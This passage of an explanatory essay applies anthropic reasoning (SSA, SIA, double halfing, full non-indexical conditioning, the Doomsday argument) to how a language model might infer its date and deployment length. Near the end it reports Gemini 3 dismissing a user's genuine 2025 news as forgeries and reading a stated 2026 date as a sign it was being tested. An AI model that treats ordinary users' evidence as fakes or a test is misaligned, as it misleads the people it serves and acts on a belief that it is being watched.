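Under SIA, the model also multiplies its credence in each history by the number of runs in it. Long contains three times as many runs as Short, so Long rises to 3/4 and Short falls to 1/4. The credence in the first 12 months becomes

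1/4 × 1 + 3/4 × 1/3 = 1/2.

The expected time since release is 12 months under SSA and 15 months under SIA.

Suppose the model then reads a reliable statement that it is still in its first 12 months of service. Ordinary conditioning means ruling out whatever conflicts with the new evidence and rescaling the remaining credences to add up to 1. Under SSA, the model had a credence of 1/2 in being early in Short and 1/6 in being early in Long, so its credence in Short rises to 3/4. Under SIA, it had a credence of 1/4 in each, so its credences in Short and Long return to 1/2.

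Double halfers agree with SSA before the model reads the statement and with SIA afterwards. They cannot get from the first set of credences to the second by ordinary conditioning, so they need a different updating rule or a different description of what has happened.

| | Long, date unknown | First 12 months, date unknown | Long, after learning that it is early |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIA (thirder) | 3/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
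| SSA with the model's own runs (Lewis's halfer) | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/4 |
| Double halfer | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/2 |

SSA and SIA give different credences because Short and Long contain different numbers of runs, not because they differ in length. If Short had three times the monthly traffic of Long, both histories would contain the same number of runs, and SSA and SIA would both give the first 12 months a credence of 2/3.

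### Elga's argument for 1/3

Elga first supposes that Beauty learns the coin landed Tails. She should then give Monday and Tuesday equal credence, by the principle of indifference. Learning Tails only rules out Heads, so she should already have given Tails-and-Monday and Tails-and-Tuesday equal credence when she woke.

He then points out that the researchers could toss the coin on Monday evening, since they have to wake Beauty on Monday either way, and that this should make no difference to her credences. If she learned that it was Monday, she would know that a fair coin was still to be tossed, so her credence in Heads should be 1/2. Before she learned this, she must therefore have given Heads-and-Monday the same credence as Tails-and-Monday. All three possibilities then have equal credence, so her credence in Heads is 1/3.

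The same argument works for the deployment if the developer waits until the end of month 12 and then tosses a fair coin to decide whether to retire the model or keep it for two more years. By indifference, the three years of Long have equal credence. A model that learns it is in its first year knows that nobody has tossed the coin yet, so it should consider Short and Long equally likely. The one year of Short therefore has the same credence as each year of Long, which gives Short a credence of 1/4 and Long 3/4, the same as under SIA.

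Elga acknowledges that the result is unusual. Beauty's credence in Heads drops from 1/2 on Sunday to 1/3 on Monday, although she has learned nothing that rules out a possible world and has not yet taken the drug. He explains that her position in time has become relevant to the coin. If it is Monday, Heads has a chance of 1/2, and if it is Tuesday, Heads is impossible. Her credence is an average of these two values, weighted by how likely she thinks each day is. Similarly, the model's credence in Short is a weighted average of 1/2, for the first year, and 0, for any later time.

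Lewis rejects the claim that Beauty should give Heads 1/2 once she knows it is Monday. Double halfers accept it, but deny that it settles what her credences should have been before she knew the day. The claim seems to follow from the Principal Principle, Lewis's own rule that credences should match known chances. But the rule does not apply to people with "inadmissible" evidence, which is evidence about the outcome that does not come from knowing the chances. Bostrom (2007), in *Sleeping beauty and self-location*, argues that nobody can say whether Beauty's evidence is inadmissible without first solving the problem, so he tests Elga's answer by its consequences in other cases.

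### The presumptuous philosopher

In one of Bostrom's cases, Beauty wakes on a million more days if the coin lands Tails. If she follows Elga's reasoning, she gives Heads a credence of about one in a million, even though the coin is fair and nobody has tossed it yet.

In another case, physicists have narrowed their search for a theory of everything to two candidates. Their evidence supports both equally, but one implies a trillion trillion observers and the other a trillion times as many. When the physicists are about to do a simple experiment to decide between them, a presumptuous philosopher tells them not to bother, because SIA already makes the second theory about a trillion times more likely. Bostrom adds that cosmologists face a real version of this choice, between a finite and an infinite universe. Someone who reasoned as thirders do would be certain that the universe is infinite,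 whatever the measurements showed.

Meacham's *Sleeping Beauty and the Dynamics of De Se Beliefs* makes a related objection, which he credits to Tim Maudlin. Suppose you think there is a small chance that someone is constantly building brains in vats whose experiences match yours. On Meacham's reading of Elga's view, your credence in this should keep rising as the supposed number of brains grows, until you are almost certain that you are one of them.

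A model that gives Long a credence of 3/4 is presumptuous in the same sense, because the evidence about the developer's plans favours neither history. But this objection is weak when only the length of service is unknown. An employee of the developer who can see a calendar would give Long a credence of 1/2 during the first year and be certain of it afterwards. The undated model does not know whether the first year is over. If it thinks the two possibilities are equally likely, its credence in Long should be halfway between 1/2 and 1, which is 3/4. Its credence is higher than 1/2 only because the first year may already be over.

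The model and the employee agree as soon as the model learns the date. Only the SIA credences both treat the three years of Long equally and lead to this agreement by ordinary conditioning. Because the deployment is finite, SIA cannot make the model certain of Long the way it makes the cosmologist certain of an infinite universe.

The objection is stronger when the scale of deployment is unknown. Suppose the model will be in service for exactly 12 months, and the bare question will arrive either a million times or a billion times. If the prior odds are even, SIA favours the billion by 1,000 to 1. Learning the date does not reduce these odds, because the larger history has 1,000 times as many runs in every month. The employee might check the traffic logs and find that the model is wrong. Favouring the larger history does not harm the estimate of the date if traffic follows the same pattern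 over the year in both histories, but popular models may well stay in service longer. If Long also has ten times the monthly traffic of Short, the results differ more than before.

| Long has ten times the monthly traffic | SSA | SIA |
|---|---|---|
| Long, date unknown | 50% | 97% |
| First 12 months, date unknown | 67% | 35% |
| Long, after learning that it is early | 25% | 91% |

Unlikely histories can also dominate the estimate under SIA. If there is a 1 percent chance that an automated program will send the question often enough to multiply the number of runs by 1,000, SIA raises that chance to 91 percent. One could check whether this is reasonable against logs from many models. If one model in a hundred gets that much traffic and the others get the usual amount, about 91 percent of all runs on the question belong to such models. But if the 1 percent only reflects ignorance about one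 model, no such population exists, and the model is in much the same position as the presumptuous philosopher.

### Lewis's argument for 1/2 and the Doomsday argument

In his 2001 reply to Elga, David Lewis argued that Beauty's credence in Heads should stay at 1/2 when she wakes, as it was on Sunday. *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers* (Ackermans, 2026) traces his answer to the principle that only new relevant evidence can change a rational person's credences. Lewis held that waking gives Beauty no such evidence about the coin.

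Lewis gives the two Tails wakings equal credence, 1/4 each. If Beauty then learns that it is Monday, she rules out Tails-and-Tuesday, and ordinary conditioning raises her credence in Heads from 1/2 to 2/3, even though the coin is fair and has not yet been tossed. Lewis accepted this, arguing that Beauty has received evidence about the future, namely that she is not now in it. Bostrom replies that waking up during the experiment could count as the same kind of evidence, and that Lewis gives no reason to treat learning the day as relevant to the coin but waking up as irrelevant.

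In the deployment example, Lewis's view corresponds to SSA, under which learning that it is early raises the probability of Short from 1/2 to 3/4. This is a small version of the Doomsday argument, which concerns the survival of humanity. According to *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers*, Brandon Carter and John Leslie introduced the argument, and Richard Gott and Holger Nielsen independently arrived at similar ones.

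The argument compares two possible futures. In one, humanity dies out fairly soon, and in the other it survives and spreads to other planets, so that far more people live in total. About 50 billion people were born before those alive today. If you reason as though you were a random human, it would be unsurprising to be born this early in a short history and very surprising in a long one. Your early birth is therefore evidence that humanity will not last long. Gerig, Olum and Vilenkin (2013), in *Universal Doomsday*, write the result as

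P(L | early) = P(L) / (P(L) + R × P(S)),

where P(S) and P(L) are the prior credences in the short and long histories, and R is the number of people in the long history divided by the number in the short one. They suggest that R could easily be a billion, which would make an early end almost certain unless the prior probability of one was tiny. In the deployment example, R is 3 and both priors are 1/2, so the credence in Long is 1/4, as in the table.

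SIA cancels the Doomsday argument completely. A history with R times as many people starts with R times the credence, and the evidence of being early then divides that credence by R. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (Brewer, Lewis and Goodman, 2026), which applies such reasoning to life on other planets, describes the same cancellation but accepts the Doomsday argument. Critics point out that the argument also works in reverse. The sole survivor of a disaster, knowing she was the last human, would have to conclude that relatively few people had lived before her. Brewer and colleagues consider this inference correct. They reply that any statistical method will mislead people with untypical evidence, and that the survivor would have good independent evidence about the size of past populations.

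Good evidence about length of service would similarly limit the effect on a model. If records of earlier models made Long nine times as likely as Short, then under SSA, learning that it was early in its service would reduce that ratio to three. The model's credence in Long would fall from 90 to 75 percent, but Long would still be more likely than Short.

Lewis's view does much worse when the histories differ greatly in length. In an example from Bostrom, Beauty knows that it is Monday and that someone is about to toss a fair coin ten times. If all ten land Heads, she will not wake again. Otherwise, she will wake on a million more days. The chance of ten Heads is less than one in a thousand, but on Lewis's view she should be 99.8 percent confident of it and accept a bet that looks ruinous. Similarly, suppose a developer tosses a coin on the evening of a model's release to decide whether to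 retire it that night or after 1,000 days. If the question arrives equally often every day, a model that knows it is the day of release should, on this view, be 99.9 percent confident of being retired that night, while the employee about to toss the coin would say 50 percent.

This seems more serious than SIA's presumption when only the length is unknown. The SIA model's probabilities differ from the employee's only while it lacks the date, whereas the SSA model's differ from hers even when both have the date. If the developer tossed a separate coin for each of a hundred models, it would retire about half of them on the first night. A defender of SSA could reply that a hundred models are a different case, because the reference class could then include all of their runs.

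Ackermans has a newer argument against Lewis that uses only principles Lewis accepts. Suppose Beauty has a lucid dream on both mornings, whichever way the coin lands. While she dreams, the coin has no bearing on her situation, so her credence in Heads is still 1/2. It could be Monday or Tuesday, so she has four possibilities, each with a credence of 1/4. When the researchers wake her, she rules out Heads-and-Tuesday, because after Heads they would have let her sleep through Tuesday. Ordinary conditioning leaves three equal possibilities, so her credence in Heads drops to 1/3.

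A deployment could include something similar. Suppose that in both Short and Long, runs with the same opening line arrive at a steady rate for 36 months. They come from users while the model is in service, and afterwards from a program that tests an archived copy. Both histories then contain the same number of these runs, so SSA and SIA agree. A model that has read only the opening line gives a credence of 1/6 to each of the three years in each history. If the next line shows that it is talking to a user, it can rule out the second and third years of Short. Four equally likely possibilities remain, and three of them are in Long, so its credence in Long is 3/4.

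Lewis's defenders could answer that the original problem has no dreams and the original deployment has no archive. Ackermans replies that having dreamed gives Beauty no evidence about the coin. Anyone who thinks rational credences depend only on evidence should therefore give the same answer with and without dreams. This is a good argument, but someone could resist it by holding that how a person got her evidence also matters. The archive also exposes a weakness in applying SSA to the model's own runs. The model's credences in undated conversations with users then depend on whether the developer tests an old copy after retiring it, even though these tests don't affect any conversation.

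### Double halfers and the rule for updating

Double halfers want to avoid both the presumptuous philosopher problem and Lewis's confidence in Heads before the coin is tossed. They assign Heads a probability of 1/2 both when Beauty wakes and after she learns that it is Monday. Meacham derives this from a rule he calls compartmentalized conditionalization, and notes that Joseph Halpern and Mark Tuttle had already proposed essentially the same rule.

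Under this rule, a person first divides her credence among possible worlds by ordinary conditioning, considering only which worlds her evidence rules out. She then divides the credence in each world among the positions she might occupy in it. Learning that it is Monday rules out a position in the Tails world but leaves both worlds possible, so her credences in Heads and Tails do not change. In the deployment example, learning that it is early rules out two years of Long but not Long itself, so the credence in Long stays at 1/2 and all of it moves to the first year.

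Meacham supports the rule by showing that Lewis's alternative also has strange consequences. In his example, an enemy plans to create a huge number of brains in vats at midnight, all with experiences matching yours, and to destroy them an hour later. You know she carries out her threats, so you are nearly certain she will do it. On Lewis's view, once the brains are gone, you should become nearly certain that they never existed, even if you watched her create and destroy them. The SSA model makes the same kind of inference on a small scale. When it learns that it is not in the later years of Long, it becomes less confident that there will be any later years.

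The best-known objection to double halfing comes from Michael Titelbaum. In his version of the experiment, the researchers toss a second coin on Tuesday, which affects nothing. Pust's *No Double-Halfer Embarrassment* calculates how confident a double halfer should be, on waking, that today's coin will land Heads. If Monday's coin lands Heads, Beauty is awake only on Monday, so today's coin lands Heads. This possibility contributes 1/2. The other possibility is that today is Tuesday and Tuesday's coin lands Heads, which contributes 1/8 if Monday and Tuesday are equally likely given Tails on Monday's coin. The total is 5/8, although Beauty knows that today's coin is fair and that nobody has tossed it yet.

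The deployment example has the same problem. Suppose the developer tosses a fair coin at the end of each year of service. Heads on the first toss retires the model, and later tosses have no effect. A double halfer's undated model has a credence of 1/2 in Short, where this year's coin lands Heads, and 1/3 in being in the second or third year of Long, where Heads has a chance of 1/2. Its credence that this year's coin will land Heads is therefore 1/2 + 1/6, or 2/3. Under SIA, that credence is 1/4 + 1/4, or 1/2.

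Pust agrees that double halfers must accept the figure of 5/8, but denies that this is a special problem for them. He identifies two ways of reasoning from known chances to credences, one that starts from the chance that a fair coin lands Heads and arrives at 1/2, and another that starts from the chances of the possible outcomes of the whole experiment and arrives at 5/8. Neither uses more specific information than the other, so in his view they undermine each other, and the known chances do not determine which credence is right.

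In *A double-halfer embarrassment*, Ackermans (2025) answers that thirders have a reason to reject the second way of reasoning. Once Beauty is awake, she knows that either it is Monday or Monday's coin landed Tails. That is evidence for Tails, so she can no longer assume that the chance of 1/2 applies to Monday's coin. Double halfers have to say that the chance still applies to Monday's coin but not to the coin the researchers are about to toss today, and Ackermans finds no good argument for holding both.

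The archive example raises another difficulty for Meacham's rule. After reading the opening line, a model has a credence of 1/6 in each year of each history. It then learns that it is talking to a user, which rules out the second and third years of Short but doesn't rule out either history. Under Meacham's rule, the credence in Short stays at 1/2 and is now entirely on the first year. The credence in that year has tripled, while the credence in the first year of Long is still 1/6. Yet a conversation with a user was equally certain in both years, so the evidence does not favour either. Ackermans makes the same objection about Beauty's dreams. This seems a serious flaw to accept in order to avoid a moderate amount of presumption.

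### Bostrom's hybrid model

Bostrom accepts the double halfer's credences but denies that they violate ordinary conditioning. In his model, Beauty before she learns that it is Monday and Beauty afterwards are different "agent-parts", or stages of an agent.

Bostrom argues that ordinary conditioning assumes this change of stage makes no difference to the question. That is nearly always true, so people can ignore the change. In Beauty's case, however, the later stage knows what day it is, so it is not one of the stages the earlier one might have been, none of which knew the day. He therefore holds that the later stage need not adopt the earlier stage's conditional credence in Heads, which is 2/3. The later stage can compare only the possible stages that know it is Monday. There is one of these after Heads and one after Tails, so its credence in Heads is 1/2.

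This description suits language models better than people. A run with a date usually did not develop from a run without one, so it is natural to treat their credences separately. A deployment history contains both kinds, and the model can compare undated runs with undated runs and early dated runs with early dated runs. If the two histories contain equal numbers of early dated runs, a model that learns it is early should consider Short and Long equally likely. The description is less convincing for a run that begins without a date and then finds one through a web search. Because this is still the same run, with its earlier text in context, anyone defending the description has to explain why the run's earlier conditional credences no longer apply.

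Another objection is that the thirders' argument about long-run frequencies seems to rule out a credence of 1/2 if the researchers repeat the experiment many times. Bostrom agrees that 1/2 would be wrong in that case and shows that his model does not recommend it. Over many repetitions, the total number of wakings is almost fixed, and about a third of all actual wakings follow Heads. If Beauty knows that the experiment is repeated many times and cannot tell which repetition she is in, her credence in Heads for the present one should therefore be about 1/3. It should be 1/2 with one experiment and 5/12 with two.

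Beauty's credence about the present toss thus depends on whether other tosses take place, even though they don't influence this one. Bostrom's reason is that Beauty should count only actual wakings, not merely possible ones. In a single experiment, the thirder compares wakings that cannot all happen, since the coin lands only one way. When there are many experiments, wakings after heads and wakings after tails both happen, and Beauty could be in any of them.

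### When there are many models

Developers have released many language models and have kept some in service longer than others. Suppose they serve half of a large number of models for 12 months and half for 36, with equal monthly traffic, and a model does not know which half it belongs to. Each long-served model has three times as many runs as each short-served one, so three quarters of all runs belong to long-served models. Under SSA, with the runs of all these models as the reference class, the credence in Long is therefore 3/4, the same as under SIA. Half of all runs fall in a model's first 12 months, and these early runs are split equally between short-served and long-served models. If the model learns that its run is early, its credence in Long returns to 1/2.

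This holds even if the model's training text makes its identity obvious. A run chosen at random from the whole class is three times as likely to belong to this model if the model is Long, because the model then has three times as many runs. Gerig and colleagues reason the same way about humanity. If the universe contains many civilizations, some short-lived and some long-lived, a random individual is more likely to be in any given long-lived civilization than in any given short-lived one. Finding oneself early in a civilization's history exactly cancels this advantage, so the original Doomsday argument fails.

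The number of models does not have to be large. The table below gives the SSA results when each developer tosses a separate fair coin to choose between Short and Long, and the reference class contains all the models' runs.

| Number of models | Long, date unknown | First 12 months, date unknown | Long, after learning that it is early |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 25% |
| 2 | 63% | 58% | 36% |
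| 10 | 73% | 51% | 47% |
| Very many | 75% | 50% | 50% |

With ten models, SSA and SIA already differ by less than three percentage points. This result depends on including other models' runs in the reference class. The choice of class therefore affects the credence in Long, although Brewer and colleagues conclude that it does not affect substantive conclusions as long as the class is large enough for the question. Their Doomsday calculation allows for this effect, because widening the class introduces a factor for the narrower class's share of the wider one. In the deployment example, that share depends on how long the model stays in service.

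Part of the Doomsday argument survives if we don't know what proportion of models stay in service for a long time. *Philosophical Implications of Inflationary Cosmology* calls this part "universal doomsday". A random individual is more likely to live early in their civilization's history if most civilizations in the universe die young. Living early is therefore evidence that most civilizations die young, and that one's own probably will too. Similarly, being early in its deployment gives a model evidence that developers generally retire their models early.

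The effect is much smaller than in the original argument. Gerig and colleagues consider the case in which every proportion of long-lived civilizations is equally likely at the start. If long-lived civilizations are R times larger than short-lived ones, the credence that one's own civilization is long-lived, after learning that it is early, is 1/ln R − 1/(R − 1). When R is a million, this is about 7 percent, compared with about one in a million under the original argument. When R is 3, it is 41 percent, which is between the 25 percent that SSA gives for a single model and the 50 percent it gives when exactly half of a large number of models are long-served.

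The full Doomsday argument returns if every case must have the same outcome. *The Doomsday Argument in Many Worlds* (2012), by Gerig and colleagues, shows that the original formula holds for someone who believes that either all civilizations are short-lived or all are long-lived. The equivalent for language models would be a single fact that determines how long all of them stay in service, such as whether a future law will require developers to retire every model after 12 months. Under SSA, a model that learns it is early should have a credence of 3/4 that the law will pass, however many other models there are. Under SIA or the double-halfer view, its credence should be 1/2.

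The disagreement about length is therefore limited to facts that are the same for every model. When length of service varies between models, past records can show how, and SSA with the wider reference class gives the same answer as SIA. Records cannot settle the disagreement about a common fact, because there is only one outcome to observe. Gerig and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether to accept SIA. But a model that used SSA and knew the date would be more confident that the law would pass than a legislator with the same evidence about the vote, solely because the law would reduce the number of times anyone used the model. That is a good reason to prefer 1/2 once the date is known.

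## How the prompt should change the estimate

In the examples so far, a model learned about its place in time from a single reliable statement, for example that it was in its first 12 months of service. Prompts are rarely so direct. A user may paste an error log, mention a phone that does not appear in the training text, or ask for help with a letter that someone could have written in any year. Each of these can make some dates more likely than others, and Bayes' rule gives the size of the change.

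### Bayes' rule over dates

Let c be the context, and let P(d) be the model's credence in date d before it considers what the context contains. Then

P(d | c) = P(d) × P(c | d) / Σ P(d′) × P(c | d′),

where the sum covers every possible date d′. The term P(c | d), called the likelihood, is the chance that a run at date d receives this context. Only the ratios between likelihoods matter. A very rare context leaves the estimate unchanged if it is equally rare at every date.

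For a model that knows its deployment history, this is the same calculation as counting runs. If P(d) is the share of all runs that take place at date d, and P(c | d) is the share of that date's runs that begin with c, their product is proportional to the number of runs at d that begin with c. But nobody can look up a count for a long prompt that has only occurred once. The model can still use Bayes' rule with a rougher judgement of how much more typical such a prompt is of one date than of another.

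That judgement depends on how the text got into the context. In *Existential Bias*, Hansen (2023) argues that one should find rational self-locating credences by modelling how agents acquire their evidence, an approach that Bradley and Halpern also take. The words "March 3, 2027" are strong evidence of the present date if software inserts the current date automatically, but much weaker evidence if a user typed them into a short story.

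### What different features reveal

In the earlier example, a model's training text ends in January and its developer releases it on July 1. Suppose runs of all kinds follow the traffic in that example, so 20 percent fall in the year of release, 70 percent in the next year and 10 percent in the year after. The table uses invented likelihoods to show how different contexts would change these shares.

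| What the context contains | Release year | Next year | Year after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing considered yet | 20% | 70% | 10% |
| A stated date in the year after | 2% | 7% | 91% |
| An unfamiliar version of a known product | 10% | 70% | 20% |
| A log whose newest entry is from November of the next year | 0% | 80% | 20% |
| A programming task with no unfamiliar product | 20% | 70% | 10% |
| A summary of technology news with no unfamiliar product | 49% | 49% | 2% |

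A stated date changes the estimate most, because runs at other dates seldom contain it. The table assumes that 95 percent of dated runs in the last year state a date in that year, and that 1 percent of dated runs in each earlier year also state a date in the last year, by mistake or on purpose.

The name of a product or event is strong evidence against dates before it existed, but hardly any evidence against later dates, because people go on mentioning things for years. A name that is missing from the training text is also ambiguous, since it might be new, obscure or misspelt. The table uses assumed rates for prompts containing such a name: 2 percent in the release year, 4 percent in the next and 8 percent in the year after.

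A forum post describes how Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a Google model, failed to use this kind of evidence. When the poster used it to clean up speech transcripts, it changed "Claude Sonnet 5" to "Sonnet 3.5" and "Opus 4" to "Opus 3". The original names could reasonably have been speech recognition errors, but companies usually number their products in order, so one would expect to see version numbers slightly higher than any in the training text a year later.

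A file timestamp gives the earliest possible present date, if the clock was right. How much later the present might be depends on how quickly people use such files. The table assumes that people are five times as likely to paste a log in the month of its newest entry as in the following month, and 20 times as likely as in any month after that. If they were equally likely to paste it in every later month, the last year's share would be 75 percent instead of 20, because most of the remaining traffic falls in that year.

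The absence of a feature is informative only if the model would expect to find it. Most programming tasks wouldn't mention a new product in any year, so its absence is almost no evidence about the date. A summary of the week's technology news usually would mention one, and the assumed chances in the table are 30, 80 and 95 percent for the three years. A summary that contains only familiar names therefore points to an early date.

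The lack of a stated date can be evidence too. Suppose 20 percent of runs in the first two years have no date, but 60 percent of runs in the third year have none, because by then most of the traffic comes from old programs whose developers never included one. An undated context then raises the probability that it is the third year from 10 to 25 percent.

### Full non-indexical conditioning

When the deployment history is unknown, the context can also change the model's credences in the possible histories. The size of this change depends on whether the model conditions on "this run has context c" or only on "at least one run has context c".

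*Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* (Neal, 2006) argues for leaving out the word "this". Under Neal's rule, full non-indexical conditioning (FNC), people should condition only on the fact that someone exists with exactly their memories, down to the smallest detail. Neal considers SSA and SIA ad hoc because both need a reference class, which FNC does not. He objects that the choice of class reflects an ethical judgement, if it reflects anything, and so should not affect beliefs about facts.

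The details matter even when they seem irrelevant. In one of Neal's examples, you are in an experiment with between 1 and 20 subjects, each number being equally likely. Every subject sits in a separate room, tosses a coin three times and writes down the result. Yours is Heads, Tails, Tails. If you condition only on the fact that some subject wrote this sequence, the probability that there are 20 subjects is 6.9 percent, and the probability that there is only one is 0.93 percent.

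Neal argues that this leaves out most of your evidence. You also know that a subject with your hair colour, your schooling and your opinion of rice pudding wrote down the sequence. Any given subject has only a tiny chance of matching this description, so the chance that someone matches it is almost exactly proportional to the number of subjects. The probability that there were 20 subjects is then 9.5 percent, and the probability that there was only one is 0.48 percent. You get the same figures by reasoning with the word "I" if you take into account that a larger experiment was more likely to recruit you.

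Beauty's wakings also differ in small ways, such as her heart rate or the direction a fly crawls on the wall. Any particular experience she has on waking had two chances to occur if the coin landed Tails and one if it landed Heads. FNC therefore gives Heads a credence of 1/3, the thirder's answer.

Neal supports this answer with a case that involves no memory loss. A sailor knows a woman in each of two ports and tosses a coin. If it lands Tails, he will have a child with each woman. If it lands Heads, he will have a child only with the woman whose city is listed first in *The Sailor's Guide to Ports*. Suppose you are his child and know all this, but have never seen the guide. Your birth was certain after Tails and had a chance of 1/2 after Heads, so your credence in Heads should be 1/3. If you then learn that the guide lists your city first, your birth was certain either way, and your credence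 should return to 1/2.

Neal suggests thinking of Beauty's wakings as "children" of the Beauty who fell asleep on Sunday. The comparison fits a language model well, since its runs start from the same weights and then receive different text. Learning that one's city is listed first in the guide corresponds to learning that the run is in the first 12 months.

### Specific and generic prompts

FNC is easy to apply because a run's evidence is an exact string of tokens. Suppose Short, the 12-month deployment from the earlier example, contains 100,000 runs, Long, the 36-month deployment, contains 300,000, and the two are equally likely beforehand. If each run independently has a chance p of receiving a certain context, the chance that at least one of n runs receives it is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

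| Chance per run | Occurs at least once in Short | Occurs at least once in Long | Odds for Long | Credence in Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 0.995% | 2.96% | 2.97 to 1 | 75% |
| 1 in 1 million | 9.5% | 25.9% | 2.72 to 1 | 73% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 63.2% | 95.0% | 1.50 to 1 | 60% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.995% | almost 100% | 1.00 to 1 | 50% |

SIA gives odds of 3 to 1 in every row. FNC gives nearly the same odds when the context is rare, such as a request that includes names, figures and part of a spreadsheet. A generic context like "What year is it?" is almost certain to occur in both histories, so it favours neither, and FNC gives the halfer's answer.

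The model's credence in Long therefore depends on details that have nothing to do with Long. Suppose a company's software adds a random 20-digit request number to every prompt. The number turns even a bare question into an extremely rare context, and the model's credence in Long rises from 50 to 75 percent. Any other number would have done the same, so the model could have predicted the rise before reading the number.

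The blog post *Anthropics* raises this objection with an example about copies of a person. The universe contains either a few identical copies of you or many, with equal probability, and each copy is about to see its own sequence of random bits. FNC gives each possibility 1/2 before you see any bits, but strongly favours many copies afterwards, whatever the bits were. If the copies later forget most of the bits, their credences move back towards 1/2. A commenter on the post suggests that the earlier and later credences may answer slightly different questions. That is hard to accept for the request number, because the question of how long the developer will keep the model in service is the same before and after.

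Neal knew that FNC behaves differently when exact duplicates are likely, because once someone with your memories almost certainly exists, adding more people no longer makes a hypothesis more probable. He argues that this hardly matters for people. He roughly estimates that a brain can hold about 10 to the power of 30 billion different sets of memories, while a generous count of all the observers who ever live in the observable universe is about 10 to the power of 42. He acknowledges that everyone would have duplicates in an infinite universe, and recommends ignoring the problem for now.

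A language model cannot ignore duplicate contexts, because two people need only type the same four words to produce one. FNC is also incomplete in such cases. When a context occurs about ten times in every year of service, the model cannot work out which occasion is the present one just from knowing that the context occurs. A rare context occurs once or not at all, so the date on which it occurs is an ordinary fact about the deployment, and FNC assigns it a probability. In the top row of the table, the credence in the first 12 months is almost exactly 50 percent.

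The model then needs another principle to divide its credence among the duplicates. Elga's indifference principle divides it equally. In the bottom row, this gives a credence of 67 percent that the present date is in the first 12 months, the same as under SSA. Adding the random request number would lower that credence to 50 percent.

In *Indifference and Bias in Self-Locating Probability*, Dogramaci, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) examine rules that give some positions more probability than others. Part of the motivation is Boltzmann brains, which would form by chance from random matter and have false memories of an ordinary life. If the universe contains many such brains with memories like yours, indifference implies that you are probably one of them. A biased rule avoids this conclusion, but Dogramaci and colleagues find that it creates puzzles about how to defer to known chances. The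 same puzzles would arise if a model used a similar bias to favour runs for real users over identical test runs.

FNC has an advantage over SIA when the scale of deployment is unknown. In the earlier example, where the model is run on the bare question either a million or a billion times, FNC favours neither history, while SIA strongly favours the larger one. With a detailed context, though, FNC loses this advantage because it favours the larger history as strongly as SIA does.

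Neal answers this kind of presumption by arguing that other knowledge often limits the number of observers. In his model of life in the galaxy, a higher chance of intelligent life makes it more likely that someone like you evolves, but also more likely that another species arrives first and prevents that. In his calculation, the average estimate for a single factor, such as the chance that multi-cellular life evolves, starts at 0.111. FNC raises it to 0.137 if species never interfere with each other, but leaves it at 0.111 if interference is common enough.

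A developer's computing capacity might similarly limit the number of runs. High traffic could result from long service, low prices or automated programs. If capacity limits the total, the evidence for high traffic does not strongly support any one of these explanations.

For detailed prompts, FNC therefore supports the thirder's credence in Long without requiring a choice of reference class. It gives a much weaker reason to return to 1/2 for the bare question, because adding a meaningless number to the prompt would move the credence back to the thirder's value.

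### When a model rejects the true date

Even a correct date has little effect if the model starts out nearly certain of another one. Storyboard18's *Google's Gemini 3 fell into 'temporal shock'* (2025) reported that Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher, tested Gemini 3 a day before its release on November 18, 2025. According to BusinessGhana, the model maintained that it was 2024. When Karpathy showed it news articles, images and search results from 2025, it accused him of uploading AI-generated fakes and pointed out supposed giveaways in the images. Karpathy then realised he had not turned on the model's search tool. Once he did, the model found the same news itself, accepted the date and apologised.

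Similar reasoning appeared in early 2026, even with search turned on. Jeff Kaufman's blog post *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* quotes Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning before it answered ordinary questions. Asked who led the US Department of War, the model gave a reasonable answer, but its reasoning had treated news reports from 2026 as signs of an alternate reality or satire. Asked about the year's most surprising events, it considered whether the system clock was wrong or the user wanted predictions. In another case, the prompt gave the date as February 12, 2026, and the model took this as further evidence that it was being tested. Kaufman found that the model nearly always reached a reasonable answer, after spending a lot of time and text on such theories.

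Bayes' rule can reproduce the pattern in Karpathy's test. Suppose the chance of seeing material dated 2025 is 0.9 if it is 2025, and 0.03 if it is 2024, when such material would have to be a forgery, a story or a test. The material is then 30 times as likely in 2025 as in 2024. If the model starts with a credence of 0.02 in 2025, its new credence is

0.02 × 0.9 / (0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.03) = 0.38.

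It still considers a fake more likely than not. Starting from 0.9, the same material would raise its credence to 0.996.

More articles from the same person may not raise the model's credence that it is 2025. Someone who forged one article would probably forge another, so a forger is about as likely to supply more articles as an honest user is, and the credence stays near 0.38. Search results come from a different source. If the probability that they show 2025 is 0.95 in 2025 and 0.01 in 2024, seeing 2025 in them raises the credence to 0.98. The increase would be smaller for a model that expected tests to include simulated search results. If results showing 2025 were half as likely in a test as in a real search, its credence would rise only from 0.38 to 0.55.

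This reconstruction uses illustrative numbers and does not describe a measured mechanism. The replies may have had other causes, such as training that rewarded the model for rejecting odd claims. Karpathy suspected that his early version had an outdated system prompt. A single starting credence is also a simplification, since van Adrichem and colleagues found that the year a model states and the year implicit in its associations depend on different causal mechanisms.

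If the reconstruction is roughly right, the main mistake is the starting credence. Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* gives the model's knowledge cutoff as January 2025. A model with training data from January 2025 cannot be running in 2024, so before it reads the prompt, its credence that the year is 2025 or later should be close to 1, and even 0.9 would be too low.

The same mistake would explain why a stated date of February 2026 seemed to be evidence of a test. Someone certain that it is 2024 can explain the date only in unusual ways, because ordinary conversations in 2024 do not contain it. Since ordinary conversations in February 2026 routinely contain that date, it favours a test only if tests with that date are more common than ordinary conversations with it, which seems very unlikely.

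Surprising news in a prompt does not justify much doubt that the news is real. Suppose an event had a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening, judged from the training text. A writer inventing news would have had many events to choose from, and if the chance of inventing this one was also 1 in 1,000, the report is not evidence for or against the event being real. Writers prefer dramatic events, so a dramatic report deserves some extra suspicion. Routine details make a report more credible when they are numerous and consistent, because a forger would have to invent them all.

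### Reasons to distrust a stated date

Some distrust is still reasonable, since stated dates can be wrong. In the Google developer forum thread *Can't get AI studio to think today is NOT the future :-)*, raoul described showing a model a picture of a log from 2026 and getting the response that the log had a bug. A reply in the thread mentioned incorrect system timestamps as one possible cause of the confusion. A developer may also write a date into a prompt and forget to update it, or replay a saved conversation months later to test a new version of a program.

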